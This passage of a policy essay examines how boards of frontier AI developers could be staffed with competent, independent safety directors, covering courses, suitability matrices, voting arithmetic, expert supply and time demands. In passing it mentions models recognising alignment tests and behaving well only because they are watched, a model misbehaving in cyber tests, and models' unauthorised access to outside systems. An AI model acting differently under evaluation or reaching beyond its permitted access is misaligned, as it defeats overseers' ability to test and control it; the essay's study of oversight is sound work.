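Finally, a director should ask what the external evaluator could see and who could change its text. Limited access combined with edits by the developer should worry them. *Audit Cards* (2025) has a longer checklist that includes the evaluators' experience with similar systems, the time they spent and any earlier payments from the company. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) disclosed that it worked unpaid, with access through a software interface and some information from Anthropic. It also disclosed that Anthropic could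 review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. These terms don't show that METR softened anything, but they mean that "consistent with ours" may be weaker support than it sounds.

A director could memorise these questions in an afternoon. Competence is mostly the ability to recognise a poor answer and know what to ask next, so a useful test would have to include how directors follow up on the answers they get.

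### What existing courses teach

Courses for directors mostly explain how an ordinary company should adopt AI. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, offers several. The most substantial is its *Effective AI Oversight for Directors Certificate Program*, which was developed with Carnegie Mellon University and costs between $3,995 and $4,995. *AI Strategy and Governance* includes a two-hour workshop and awards its certificate to the board as a whole, which could presumably keep it after the directors who attended had left. *A Director's Guide to AI* takes nine hours, is marked "Basic" and requires no advance preparation. The Australian university UNSW runs a two-day course in Sydney for A$3,950.

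The best-known certificate for AI governance staff is the AIGP, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study. One sample question asks for the main purpose of an AI impact assessment. According to the *AIGP candidate handbook*, there are no prerequisites, and 85 of the 100 questions are scored.

| Course | Syllabus | Time | Assessment | Frontier risks |
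|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACD and Carnegie Mellon certificate | Data management, AI strategy, basic AI concepts, infrastructure, responsible AI, security | 22 hours online, within six months | Final exam, two attempts | No dedicated module |
| NACD workshop for whole boards | Oversight of AI strategy, innovation and risk | 2 hours | Certificate of completion | None named |
| UNSW short course | Strategy, risk, business cases, law, workforce, future trends | 2 days | None listed | None named |
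| IAPP's AIGP certificate | Principles, laws and standards, governing the development and use of AI | 30 hours of study or more | Three-hour multiple-choice exam, then 20 education credits a year | None named in the outline |

None of these outlines mentions dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or the theft of model weights, though the modules on security or risk may touch on frontier models. The omission is reasonable in a course for directors of retailers and insurers, but it would be a serious flaw in a law that let an AI developer's director qualify with "a recognised AI certificate".

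Standards bodies have concentrated on companies. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. Private firms sell courses of about five days, usually ending in an exam, that train people to audit against ISO/IEC 42001. These auditors learn to check whether a company has procedures and follows them, which would help with the filter question but not with the question about suspicion of a test.

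### What bank directors will have to know about AI

The EU's draft guidelines on the suitability of bank directors (ESMA and EBA, 2026) are probably the most developed public standard that mentions AI. In the background to the draft, EBA and ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, say it is essential for a bank's board to thoroughly understand the bank's AI applications and their risks.

Under the draft, supervisors would consider a candidate's knowledge of information technology risk as part of risk management. The board as a whole would need an appropriate understanding of information technology and security, including the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Each director would also need an appropriate understanding of the subjects for which the board is jointly accountable, so no director could ignore AI. The *Consultation paper on the review of the Joint ESMA and EBA Guidelines* from CNMV,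 Spain's securities regulator, describes AI more simply as part of a member's knowledge requirements.

Banks would have to train their directors in how the bank uses AI. New directors should get key information within a month and finish their induction within six months. A director who lacks required knowledge has at most a year to acquire it. Large banks should reassess their directors at least once a year. Simmons & Simmons advises banks to update their tables of directors' skills and link any gaps to training.

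ESMA and EBA want assessors to consider what a person did in earlier jobs, not just their degrees and length of service, and they expect non-executives to be able to challenge management constructively. They do not set a number of hours, an exam or a level of AI knowledge. An AI developer could largely adopt this approach, but it would need to assess different knowledge, because a bank's board oversees a company that uses AI, often bought from someone else, rather than one that develops it. A director who could explain why a lending model treats some applicants unfairly might do well at a bank and still be unable to judge a claim about biological weapons.

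### How quickly the knowledge dates

A year to catch up may also be too long at a frontier developer. Anthropic (2026) lists three versions of its safety framework that took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. It published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, and that model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many tests. Testing practice also changes. Internet access was standard in the British institute's cyber tests when Mythos 5 misbehaved, but it no longer is.

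Certification exams have to be updated as AI law changes. In February 2026 the IAPP expanded its exam to cover AI laws other than the EU's, according to IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*.

This evidence is indirect because it shows only how often the material changes. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a director's judgment gets worse without retraining. Some knowledge probably lasts much longer than the rest. The names of models and thresholds can be out of date within months, but asking whether a safeguard was switched on would have been just as useful in 2023. Refresher training could therefore concentrate on new kinds of failure. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* suggests practical exercises and simulated failures, similar to the simulator training that reactor operators receive.

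### Certificate, experience or a case exercise

A company or regulator could establish a candidate's competence by accepting a certificate, looking for a record of relevant experience, or having an examiner question them about a realistic case.

Research on hiring gives some guidance. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of studies on how well selection methods predict job performance. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, did best, with a correlation of about 0.42. The correlation was about 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.33 for samples of the work itself. Years of experience predicted almost nothing. These studies mostly cover ordinary employees whose managers can rate them. A director's oversight is harder to rate, so the figures apply only loosely to directors.

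They are evidence for using a structured interview built around a case and against relying on years in the field, but not against exams in general. An exam on the right knowledge might work quite well, but none of the certificates above tests that knowledge. The certificates are at least cheap and treat every candidate alike.

A record of experience is still useful for shortlisting candidates. An employer can confirm that a candidate led a team of testers or investigated a security breach, and the kind of work is better evidence of competence than its length. But directors' published biographies had too little detail for researchers to tell which members of bank risk committees were experts, so an assessor would need references and a fuller account of each candidate's work.

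The case exercise, which uses an old risk report with known flaws, most closely resembles a director's actual work. Anthropic's February 2026 report would be suitable because the company has since downgraded one of the report's verdicts. The examiner would note whether the candidate asked which traffic the filters covered, then give a vague answer and see how the candidate responded. Because the error is now known, the examiner could mark the exercise without settling a scientific dispute. However, the exercise tests candidates on past errors, and future ones may not resemble them.

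Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose something similar for people who evaluate AI systems, modeled on the proficiency tests that analysts in forensic laboratories take. Some tests could be hidden among an evaluator's routine cases to show whether the skill carries over into daily work. Hiding a test in a board paper would be much riskier, because directors might make a real decision based on it.

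Certification is hard mainly because somebody has to decide which answers are right. Kalkar and colleagues found that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that fewer than 5 percent of the documents cited an established standard or certification and that over half did not specify the auditor's role.

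Good technique would not establish competence either. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, a person can correctly apply a method that cannot support the conclusion. This may happen when a model recognises an alignment test. Competent people also disagree about whole reports. If an examiner in February had required candidates to agree that the risk from automated research was very low, METR's reviewers would have failed. An exam written by the small pool of current evaluators could also favour one school of thought.

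Certification could still cover the parts of AI safety competence that people agree on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes accrediting auditors in tiers, with a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and separate endorsements for specialities. A basic exam for directors could cover what weights are, how a test can understate a model's ability and what the law requires. It would screen out people who knew almost nothing, but passing it would be weak evidence that someone could judge a safety argument.

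California's Government Operations Agency will soon have to decide what counts as expertise in evaluating AI. Under SB 813, which the state enacted in September 2026, organisations that evaluate AI can earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The agency's criteria will apply to organisations rather than directors, but lawmakers could use them as a first draft of criteria for directors.

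## Must every director be an expert, or only the board together?

Even if lawmakers agreed on what AI safety competence means, they would still have to decide how many directors need it. An individual minimum requires every director to reach a set level of knowledge. Under collective suitability, the last of the five bank criteria, one director can make up for what another lacks. European bank supervisors apply both standards.

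Their approach to computer systems combines the two. Supervisors had found that banks' boards knew too little about the subject. The ECB's *New policy for more bank board expertise on ICT and security risks* (2024) requires every director to have a sufficient understanding of information and communication technology (ICT) and security risks. At least one non-executive should also have recent expertise, for which the ECB considers five years of practical experience adequate. The imaginary security chief from the telephone company, with her eight years, would probably meet the higher standard, but her colleagues would still have to learn the basics.

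### How a suitability matrix works

A suitability matrix is a table that sets a board's members against the fields of knowledge the board needs. ESMA and EBA (2026) list fourteen fields in their draft guidelines, including accounting, law, strategic planning, computer security and each of the bank's main activities. They also provide a template matrix, which a bank may adapt or replace with its own method. The National Bank of Belgium, in *Collective suitability*, wants banks to use a matrix in any case.

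The bank does the scoring, and its nomination committee, or its non-executives if it has no such committee, reports the result to the full board. The bank assesses executives and non-executives separately because the non-executives must be able to challenge the executives without relying on their knowledge. At Anthropic, separate assessments would prevent the chief executive's understanding of AI from making up for a lack of it among the directors who oversee him.

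Bank supervisors see part of a board's assessment of its own expertise. When a bank proposes a director, the ECB's *Updated Fit and proper questionnaire* (2021) asks for every board member's main areas of expertise, the weaknesses in the board's composition and how far the candidate would help to fix them. If the ECB doubts that the board knows enough, it can also request the bank's full self-assessment. Without such a check, a board has a strong incentive to overrate itself.

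A gap in the matrix does not necessarily make any one director unsuitable. The bank must record the gap and then train its directors, reassign responsibilities, or recruit or replace someone. *EBA and ESMA consultation on revised joint Guidelines on the suitability assessment* (Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann) reports that a draft technical standard would also require a timeline for these remedies. A board that finds itself collectively unsuitable must immediately inform the supervisor, who can order training or a change of members.

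When a director leaves, a bank has to reassess its whole board and report the vacancy. If the departing director specialized in a critical area, the bank can explain in its next application how the successor fills the gap. Huertas and colleagues add that banks should plan for sudden departures and try to avoid replacing too many directors at once.

The draft does not specify how many experts a board needs in each field. ESMA and EBA want enough members with knowledge of each field "to allow a discussion", which suggests at least two.

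### A board of seven

The following board of a fictional AI developer has seven directors, all non-executives. A director scores 0 if they have no useful knowledge, 1 if they can follow a briefing, 2 if they can question a specialist and recognise a poor answer, and 3 if they have done or led the work themselves.

| Director | Finance | Law | Risk assessment | Security | Model testing | Incidents |
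|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software executive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Former finance chief | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Insurance risk officer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity specialist | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Drug company executive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Network engineer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

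The board has the same average score in security and model testing. But two directors have worked in security, while no director can tell a good answer about model testing from a bad one. This board would still pass if the company required an average of at least 1 in every field.

Now suppose the rule requires at least two members at level 2 or above in each critical field (risk assessment, security, model testing and incidents). The board fails on model testing, so the company replaces the software executive and the former finance chief with an outside evaluator and an academic researcher. The evaluator scores 0, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1 across the six fields, and the researcher scores 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0. A few months later, the evaluator resigns.

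| Field | Original board: average (members at 2 or above) | After the two appointments | After the evaluator resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1.6 (4) | 0.9 (2) | 1.0 (2) |
| Law | 1.4 (2) | 1.3 (2) | 1.3 (2) |
| Risk assessment | 1.6 (3) | 1.6 (3) | 1.5 (2) |
| Security | 1.0 (2) | 1.1 (2) | 1.2 (2) |
| Model testing | 1.0 (0) | 1.4 (2) | 1.2 (1) |
| Incidents | 1.7 (4) | 1.4 (3) | 1.5 (3) |

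The averages give the wrong result in all three cases. The original board passes, but the improved board fails because its finance average drops below 1, even though two members can still question the accounts. When the evaluator leaves, the finance average rises to 1.0, so the board passes again despite losing its best judge of model tests.

Counting members gives more sensible results but makes the board vulnerable to departures. After the two appointments, four of the seven directors (the cybersecurity specialist, the network engineer, the evaluator and the researcher) could each put the company in breach by leaving. The deadline for filling a vacancy would therefore matter a great deal, unless companies kept a third person in the scarcest fields.

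The improved board would also fail a modest individual minimum of level 1 in each critical field. The lawyer, the insurance risk officer and the drug company executive would fall short on security, and the researcher on incidents. A short course could probably bring all four up to level 1, but would be much less likely to take anyone from level 1 to level 2.

All of this depends on honest scores. A company could easily make the original board appear to qualify by changing two of the 1s under model testing to 2s. An assessor should ask for evidence behind every score of 2 or 3, such as the result of a case exercise.

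### The case for testing the board together

If every director had to be an AI safety expert, the company would have to find safety experts who could also read accounts, judge an acquisition and handle a lawsuit. Boards do a lot of this work, and it matters for safety too, because a developer that runs out of money may be tempted to release a model early. The rule would also require about four times as many experts as putting two on each board.

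People from different careers also notice different things. ESMA and EBA want banks to choose directors from varied backgrounds because this can reduce groupthink. A board of seven researchers might have the same weakness as the community bank boards dominated by bankers.

### The case for a minimum for everyone

Each director casts a vote, and five directors who cannot follow the evidence can outvote two who can. Suppose a board of seven has to decide whether a model is safe to release. Two experts each reach the right answer 80 percent of the time, and the other five guess, so each of them is right half the time. If they all vote independently, the chance that at least four are right is:

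(0.64 × 0.81) + (0.32 × 0.50) + (0.04 × 0.19) ≈ 0.69

The first term covers cases where both experts are right and at least two of the other five agree with them. The second covers cases where one expert is right and at least three of the five agree. The third covers cases where both experts are wrong but at least four of the five are right. The result is 69 percent, so the board is right less often than one expert deciding alone.

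If basic training raised the other five directors' accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, the board would be right 87 percent of the time. If a persuasive but mistaken paper from management lowered their accuracy to 30 percent, the board would be right only 36 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and real directors read the same papers and talk before they vote, so their errors are not independent. But the example shows that the least informed directors matter so much because they usually outnumber the others.

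Requiring a minimum level of expertise from every director also makes it harder for any of them to plead ignorance. If a bank has had serious failings, the ECB may hold a director partly responsible even if the problem was outside their own area, and may count this against them when they next seek to become a chair or an executive at a large bank.

Some evidence suggests that screening individuals is worthwhile. Faella, Scheins and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of the SSM’s fitness and propriety work for banks’ performance*, studied the euro area's supervision system from 2014 to 2023. They found that appointees about whom supervisors had concerns had a negative effect on their bank's later performance. However, those concerns can be about a candidate's available time or reputation as well as knowledge, and weaker banks may attract weaker candidates. The study also appeared in the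 ECB's working paper series and evaluates the ECB's own work.

The two standards serve different purposes, and the bank rule on computer systems seems a good model for combining them. Requiring level 1 of all seven directors would let each of them understand an expert's objection, and requiring level 2 of at least two would make it more likely that someone raises such an objection.

### Whether a group uses what its experts know

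In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student body president. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of the groups picked the best candidate. When Stasser and Titus divided the information so that each member knew different points in the best candidate's favour, fewer than a quarter did. These groups spent most of their time discussing what everyone already knew. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information.

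Dennis Stewart and Garold Stasser found in 1995 that groups brought up more of the facts that only one member knew if everyone had been told beforehand which member was the expert on what. A company could tell its directors this by showing them all its skills matrix, instead of filing it with the company secretary.

An expert director also benefits from having an ally. Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues found that one person with the right answer to a mathematics problem could usually persuade the group by proving it. On word analogies and general knowledge, the person who was right usually needed someone else to agree. Nobody can give a board a mathematical proof that a model behaved well only because it picked up signs that it was being tested. This is probably the best argument for requiring two experts instead of one.

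Most of these experiments used students who had just met and had little at stake. Directors can adjourn, ask for another paper and learn over several years whose judgment to trust. The directors Shapira and Nili interviewed also described the opposite problem, in which colleagues defer too much to the expert. Both problems could occur on the same board if directors relied on the expert when she agreed with management but found her too technical when she disagreed.

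### Advisers, staff and outside members

A board could also get expertise from outside advisers. US law lets the audit committees of listed companies hire their own advisers and makes the company pay. With the same right, a safety committee could have an evaluator examine a risk report before a release. An adviser could check a technical claim as well as an expert director could, and perhaps better, because the board could choose a specialist suited to each claim. But somebody on the board still has to notice that a claim needs checking, and the directors have to choose between advisers who disagree. An adviser who hopes for more work may also soften bad news.

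A technical secretariat would be a small permanent staff working for the board, not management. It could read raw test results, draft questions and track what executives had promised. It would also retain its knowledge when a director resigned. The main risk is that whoever controls its budget can close it. The US Congress had a similar office of about 140 staff, the Office of Technology Assessment, and stopped funding it in 1995. A secretariat could tell directors that a safety argument was weak, but the directors would still have to challenge the chief executive themselves.

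Outside specialists could also sit with directors on a committee, which might attract people who would refuse a directorship because of the legal duties. Under Delaware law, though, only directors can serve on a committee that exercises the board's powers, so a mixed committee could only advise, as the nuclear safety committees of British licensees do. A mixed committee would also be easy to abolish. In 2019 Google disbanded an outside council on AI ethics about a week after announcing it, after employees objected to some of its members. A developer could strengthen such a committee by giving its members fixed terms in the bylaws and requiring the board to record its reasons for rejecting their advice.

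None of these arrangements would fill a gap under the draft bank guidelines, because ESMA and EBA want the board's own members to have the expertise. An AI rule could let an adviser cover a vacancy for a few months, though. At the fictional developer, a hired evaluator could stand in for the one who resigned, but only one of the six remaining voting members could judge the model tests.

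## Are there enough independent experts, and do they have the time?

To replace the evaluator who resigned, the fictional developer would need someone who understands frontier models, has no close ties to the company, can stand up to a chief executive and has time to serve. Few people meet all four conditions, but the number depends heavily on who counts as an expert.

### How many people work on AI safety

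*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Outside the developers, the largest employers included Britain's AI Security Institute, with about 75, and the EU's AI Office, with about 50.

The count relies largely on organisations' websites, and readers corrected it both up and down. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had 18 technical staff, not 10. A researcher at a Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work.

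The count also leaves out people who study safety at universities but don't belong to a safety organisation. Two leading machine learning conferences accepted about 1,000 papers on AI safety in 2026, and only about 150 of them had an identifiable link to specialist organisations or funders. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks when universities and developers are included.

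Another gap in the count is developers' own staff, of whom it includes only about 110. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson found roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. This total is also rough, because companies may mean different things by safety work.

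### From 1,360 people to eight

Replacing the 110 developer staff in the 2025 count with Olson's 373 gives a total of about 1,360. The table removes people who could not serve as independent technical experts on a developer's board. The shares for seniority, ties and willingness are guesses.

| Who remains | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the two counts | None | 1,360 |
| People who don't work for a developer | Remove 373 | 990 |
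| People who do technical work | Remove 480 in policy, governance and advocacy | 510 |
| People senior enough for a board | 1 in 10 | 51 |
| People without disqualifying ties | Half | About 25 |
| People willing to serve | 3 in 10 | About 8 |

Requiring seniority excludes more people than any other criterion because the field is so young. The number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least half had joined within three years. Fellowship programmes expect another 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, but most are near the start of their careers. Meanwhile, The Conference Board (2025) found that the average age of US directors keeps rising because boards favour experience.

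It is hard to guess how many experts would be willing to serve. A researcher who becomes a director takes on legal duties, has to keep the company's secrets and can no longer criticise it freely. An evaluator would have to stop testing that company's models, and the company's competitors might stop sharing their models with the evaluator. Each appointment could therefore weaken the outside testing that boards depend on. Some of the people who know the models best also want to do other work. Mrinank Sharma, for example, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, said he hoped to study poetry.

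If each of the five leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX) needed three experts, the rule would create 15 seats. Adding Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia would raise that to 24. Most US boards have eight to twelve members, according to The Conference Board, so three experts would hold between a quarter and just over a third of the seats. At Anthropic they would hold three of seven.

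One expert could not fill several of these seats, because Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law, generally forbids a person to be a director of two competing companies. Fifteen seats would therefore need fifteen people, and many more candidates if companies were to have any choice. The list of willing researchers that Fan and Nguyen suggest would make volunteers easier to find but would not increase their number.

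### Which assumption matters most

The last four rows of the table amount to a short multiplication:

510 technical staff × 0.10 senior enough × 0.50 without ties × 0.30 willing ≈ 8 candidates

Doubling any of these numbers doubles the answer, so the assumption with the widest plausible range matters most. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Strict version | Candidates | Generous version | Candidates |
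|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an expert | 100 people | 2 | 2,000 people | 30 |
| Share senior enough | 5 percent | 4 | 20 percent | 15 |
| Share without disqualifying ties | 25 percent | 4 | 75 percent | 11 |
| Share willing to serve | 15 percent | 4 | 60 percent | 15 |

The definition of an expert has by far the largest effect on the number of candidates. If the law accepted only people whose main job is testing frontier models, the initial pool might be about 100 people at METR, Apollo Research (another nonprofit evaluator) and Britain's AI Security Institute. About half of them work for the British government and would have to resign before becoming directors. If the law also accepted university researchers and people who study AI risk more broadly, the initial pool might be 2,000.

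The estimate ranges from less than one person under all the strict assumptions to 180 under all the generous ones. That range is too wide to prove a shortage, but it does suggest that lawmakers can affect how many people qualify through the definition and the independence rules, which they write. They have less influence over seniority, which takes years to build.

### Which ties should disqualify an expert?

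Stock exchanges already define independence, but their definition would count some people with obvious conflicts of interest as independent. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director is not independent if the company employed them in the past three years or paid them more than $120,000, excluding directors' fees, in any twelve months of that period. Owning shares does not disqualify anyone. Allowing share ownership makes sense if the aim is to protect shareholders from managers, but an AI safety expert may have to recommend a delay that lowers the share price. Anthropic uses a stricter standard for its trustees, who must be "financially disinterested".

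People with shares in a developer can at least end that tie by selling them. A former Anthropic employee can sell on the stock market once any post-listing restrictions have ended. A former OpenAI employee has fewer chances to sell because the company is still private.

Research funding is a harder case. Nasdaq does not count the head of a charity as independent if the company gives the charity more than $200,000 a year or 5 percent of the charity's revenue, whichever is greater. This rule would exclude the head of a small laboratory that received a large grant from a developer, but not a researcher there whose whole salary came from the grant, even though the researcher might have more to lose.

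Developers also give outside researchers computing credits and early access to models. If lawmakers barred everyone who had accepted these, they would exclude many people who know the models well. They could instead ignore credits that any qualified researcher can get on the same terms, and count only special arrangements.

Rules against indirect funding ties could shrink the pool of experts most. Papers on AI safety credit Open Philanthropy about twelve times as often as any other charitable funder, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A rule that treated such grants as a tie to Anthropic would exclude much of the nonprofit field from that company's board. The same researchers could still serve on the boards of Meta or Alphabet, so strict rules would exclude fewer experts if they applied company by company.

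Some overseers of these organisations have already left because of competing interests. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments, according to Fan and Nguyen. Two of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust left within a year of being announced. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, left to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Paul Christiano left to join the US government's AI safety institute. People with this expertise are in demand, and their other jobs often rule them out as overseers.

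### Ways to find more candidates

The quickest remedy is to require fewer specialists in frontier models. A rule could require one member who can judge model tests and let the other two come from computer security, nuclear power, aviation or medicine. Five developers would then need five specialists, which even the pool of eight could barely supply. Requiring two specialists per board, so that each has an ally, would raise the total to ten.

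People from these other fields have experience that AI researchers often lack. Large drug trials, for example, commonly have an independent monitoring committee that sees results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. A doctor who has served on one has practised making an expensive decision on incomplete evidence. A nuclear inspector has read many safety cases that looked sound but had flaws.

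They would still have to learn how frontier models work. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and a six-week to six-month residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders. The residency might teach a future director a great deal, but because Anthropic pays for it, graduates might have to wait out a cooling-off period before joining Anthropic's board.

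The length of that period matters because developers keep losing the kind of people boards need. In February 2026, at least four senior figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Under a three-year rule, they could not join their former employers' boards until 2029. A one-year rule would let them serve from 2027, when their knowledge would be fresher, but they would also have closer friendships inside the company and might still own shares. Requiring them to sell their shares would remove the financial conflict, which is easier to measure than the friendships.

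Christiano's case shows that a longer gap can work. He left OpenAI's staff in 2021 and returned as a board member in September 2026, after founding the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advising the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026)). A rule requiring a three-year gap would have allowed his appointment, while a permanent ban on former employees would have prevented it.

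Higher pay might persuade more people to serve. Compensation Advisory Partners and MLR Media's *Private Company Board Compensation and Governance Survey* (2025) found that median pay for directors of private companies rose 25 percent in a year, and attributed the increase to heavier workloads, competition for candidates and inflation. Pay for directors of public companies rose only 3 percent, according to NACD's *Public Company Director Pay Rises 3% as Board Expectations Expand* (2026). If better pay doubled the share of experts willing to serve, the pool would grow from eight to fifteen.

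Board pay could hardly match what developers offer their best researchers, but it is attractive compared with a university salary. Large companies usually pay directors partly in shares, which would give a safety expert a reason to worry about the share price. A developer could avoid this by paying its safety directors entirely in cash.

### How many hours directors work

Directors of US public companies spent an average of 242 hours a year on board work, compared with 148 at private companies, according to a survey by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2024). Thirty percent of the directors said the work took more time than they had expected. Another recruiter's survey, Egon Zehnder's *Time Commitment*, found that directors usually spend 20 to 40 days a year on the role and chairs 40 to 60.

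Bank directors report similar time commitments. The ECB's *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM* covers 4,200 appointments between 2022 and early 2025. Ordinary non-executives expected to spend an average of 28 days a year on the role, and 52.7 days at banks with more than €100 billion in assets. One central bank's guidance, in Better Regulation's *Directors' Time Commitments* (2019), uses a nine-hour working day, which makes the 242 hours in the American survey about 27 days.

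The directors reported these figures themselves, and the ECB warns that the true ones may differ. The ECB also gives two different averages for chairs, 64.2 days in one place and 56.9 in another.

The ECB often has concerns about time commitment when it vets directors, but these concerns have become less common. In 2018 it attached a condition, obligation or recommendation about time to its decisions on around one in five non-executives. It published its first figures on directors' hours in 2019. By 2024, time accounted for less than 10 percent of all such provisions. The two percentages measure slightly different things, and some candidates may have learned how many hours to report. Still, publishing the hours that safety directors work would be an easy way to put pressure on AI developers.

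### Limits on other seats

EU law, as quoted by the EBA, limits a director of a significant bank to one executive and two non-executive directorships, or four non-executive ones. This limit is loose, because four seats at very large banks, at 52.7 days each, would take 211 of the roughly 230 working days in a year. Several seats in the same group can also count as one, and seats at mainly non-commercial organisations do not count. In the ECB's sample, 1.3 percent of non-executives held more than 15 directorships.

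In the United States, limits on how many boards a director can sit on come mostly from investors. ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, has generally opposed directors who sit on more than five listed companies' boards, and chief executives who sit on more than two besides their own. Some large fund managers set the limit at four. Insiders can outvote these investors at Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX.

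Studies disagree about how much extra board seats matter. In 2003, Stephen Ferris, Murali Jagannathan and Adam Pritchard found no sign that directors with several seats neglected their duties. In 2006, Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani found that companies performed worse when most of their outside directors held three or more seats. Successful directors get more offers, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of the extra seats. In 2019, Ronald Masulis and Emma Jincheng Zhang partly avoided this problem by looking at events that distracted directors, such as an illness or a crisis at another company. They found that companies lost value when more of their independent directors were distracted.

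Most of AI experts' other work is not on boards, so limits on board seats don't cover it. Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, is also head of a university department, co-founder and chief technical adviser of the AI security company Gray Swan, and a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. None of these jobs would count towards an investor's limit of five listed boards. Yet his committee had only four members when Fortune (2025) described it, and Kolter said its work ranged from catastrophic risks to users' mental health.

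Anthropic's directors and trustees are busy too. In May, Palazzolo (2026) listed the chief executives of Novartis and the software company Confluent among Anthropic's directors, though the Confluent executive left the board that month. Ben Bernanke, one of the trustees, is also a fellow at the Brookings Institution, according to Anthropic. These jobs take time, but they also provide an income and a reputation that do not depend on the developer.

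### One developer's year

Going by Mowshowitz and the company's documents, Anthropic released at least seven major models in 2026 (Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2), counting models launched together as one. It also produced at least two risk reports and three new versions of its safety framework. It investigated at least three sets of incidents: its models' unauthorised access to outside systems, the British institute's cyber tests and the filters that were off for 11 months.

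That makes 15 matters for a safety committee to consider. If a director worked 242 hours a year and spent half of them on ordinary board business, the director would have about eight hours for each matter. A system card can run to 200 pages. At two minutes a page, reading it would take nearly seven hours, leaving little more than an hour for questions, raw test results and the meeting.

The next table estimates how long a careful member would need. The hours are assumptions.

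| Task | Number in 2026 | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Risk reports | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| New versions of the safety framework | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Incident investigations | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| Keeping up with research | 50 weeks | 2 | 100 |
| Ordinary board business | – | – | 121 |
| **Total** | | | **496** |

This comes to about 55 nine-hour days, which is close to the average at very large European banks and roughly twice what American directors report. A person could do it alongside another job, but probably not while running a large company.

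Some weeks would take more time than the average. On these figures, a director would have needed about two days a week in the three weeks between the system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, perhaps at the start of a university term. A serious incident could take every day for a fortnight. The committee's members could each lead on different releases, but then the others would have to rely on whoever had read the papers.

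### Full-time directors or more staff?

A full-time director could easily find 55 days, and could also visit the testing teams and follow a long training run. Banking has something close to this. In 2009, Sir David Walker's review of British banks recommended that the chair of a major bank spend around two-thirds of their time on the job, and one chair in the ECB's sample declared 200 days a year.

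Serving full-time makes a director more dependent on the developer. A professor who earns part of their income from a developer can resign and go back to teaching, but a full-time director who resigns loses a whole salary and may find other developers reluctant to hire someone who has just opposed a release. Working in the same building as management every day also makes it easier to adopt its outlook. A developer could reduce the financial risk by placing the pay for a director's whole term with an outside trustee at the start, so that nobody at the company could threaten to withhold it.

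In 1991 the law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman proposed another solution, a profession of full-time directors who would each sit on about six boards. These directors would have enough time and would not depend on any one company. AI developers could not easily use this model, because the Clayton Act would keep the same expert off competing boards. The directors' other seats would have to be in different industries, where the directors would learn little about frontier models.

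A developer could also bar its safety directors from holding other board seats, or limit any outside job to half-time. But these limits make the shortage worse. If they halved the share of experts willing to serve, the pool of eight would fall to four.

A technical secretariat working for the board would avoid much of this conflict. If its staff halved the hours members spend on releases and risk reports, for example by pointing out the pages that matter, a member's total would fall from 496 to 396 hours, or 44 days. The directors could then keep their other jobs and the independence that comes with them.

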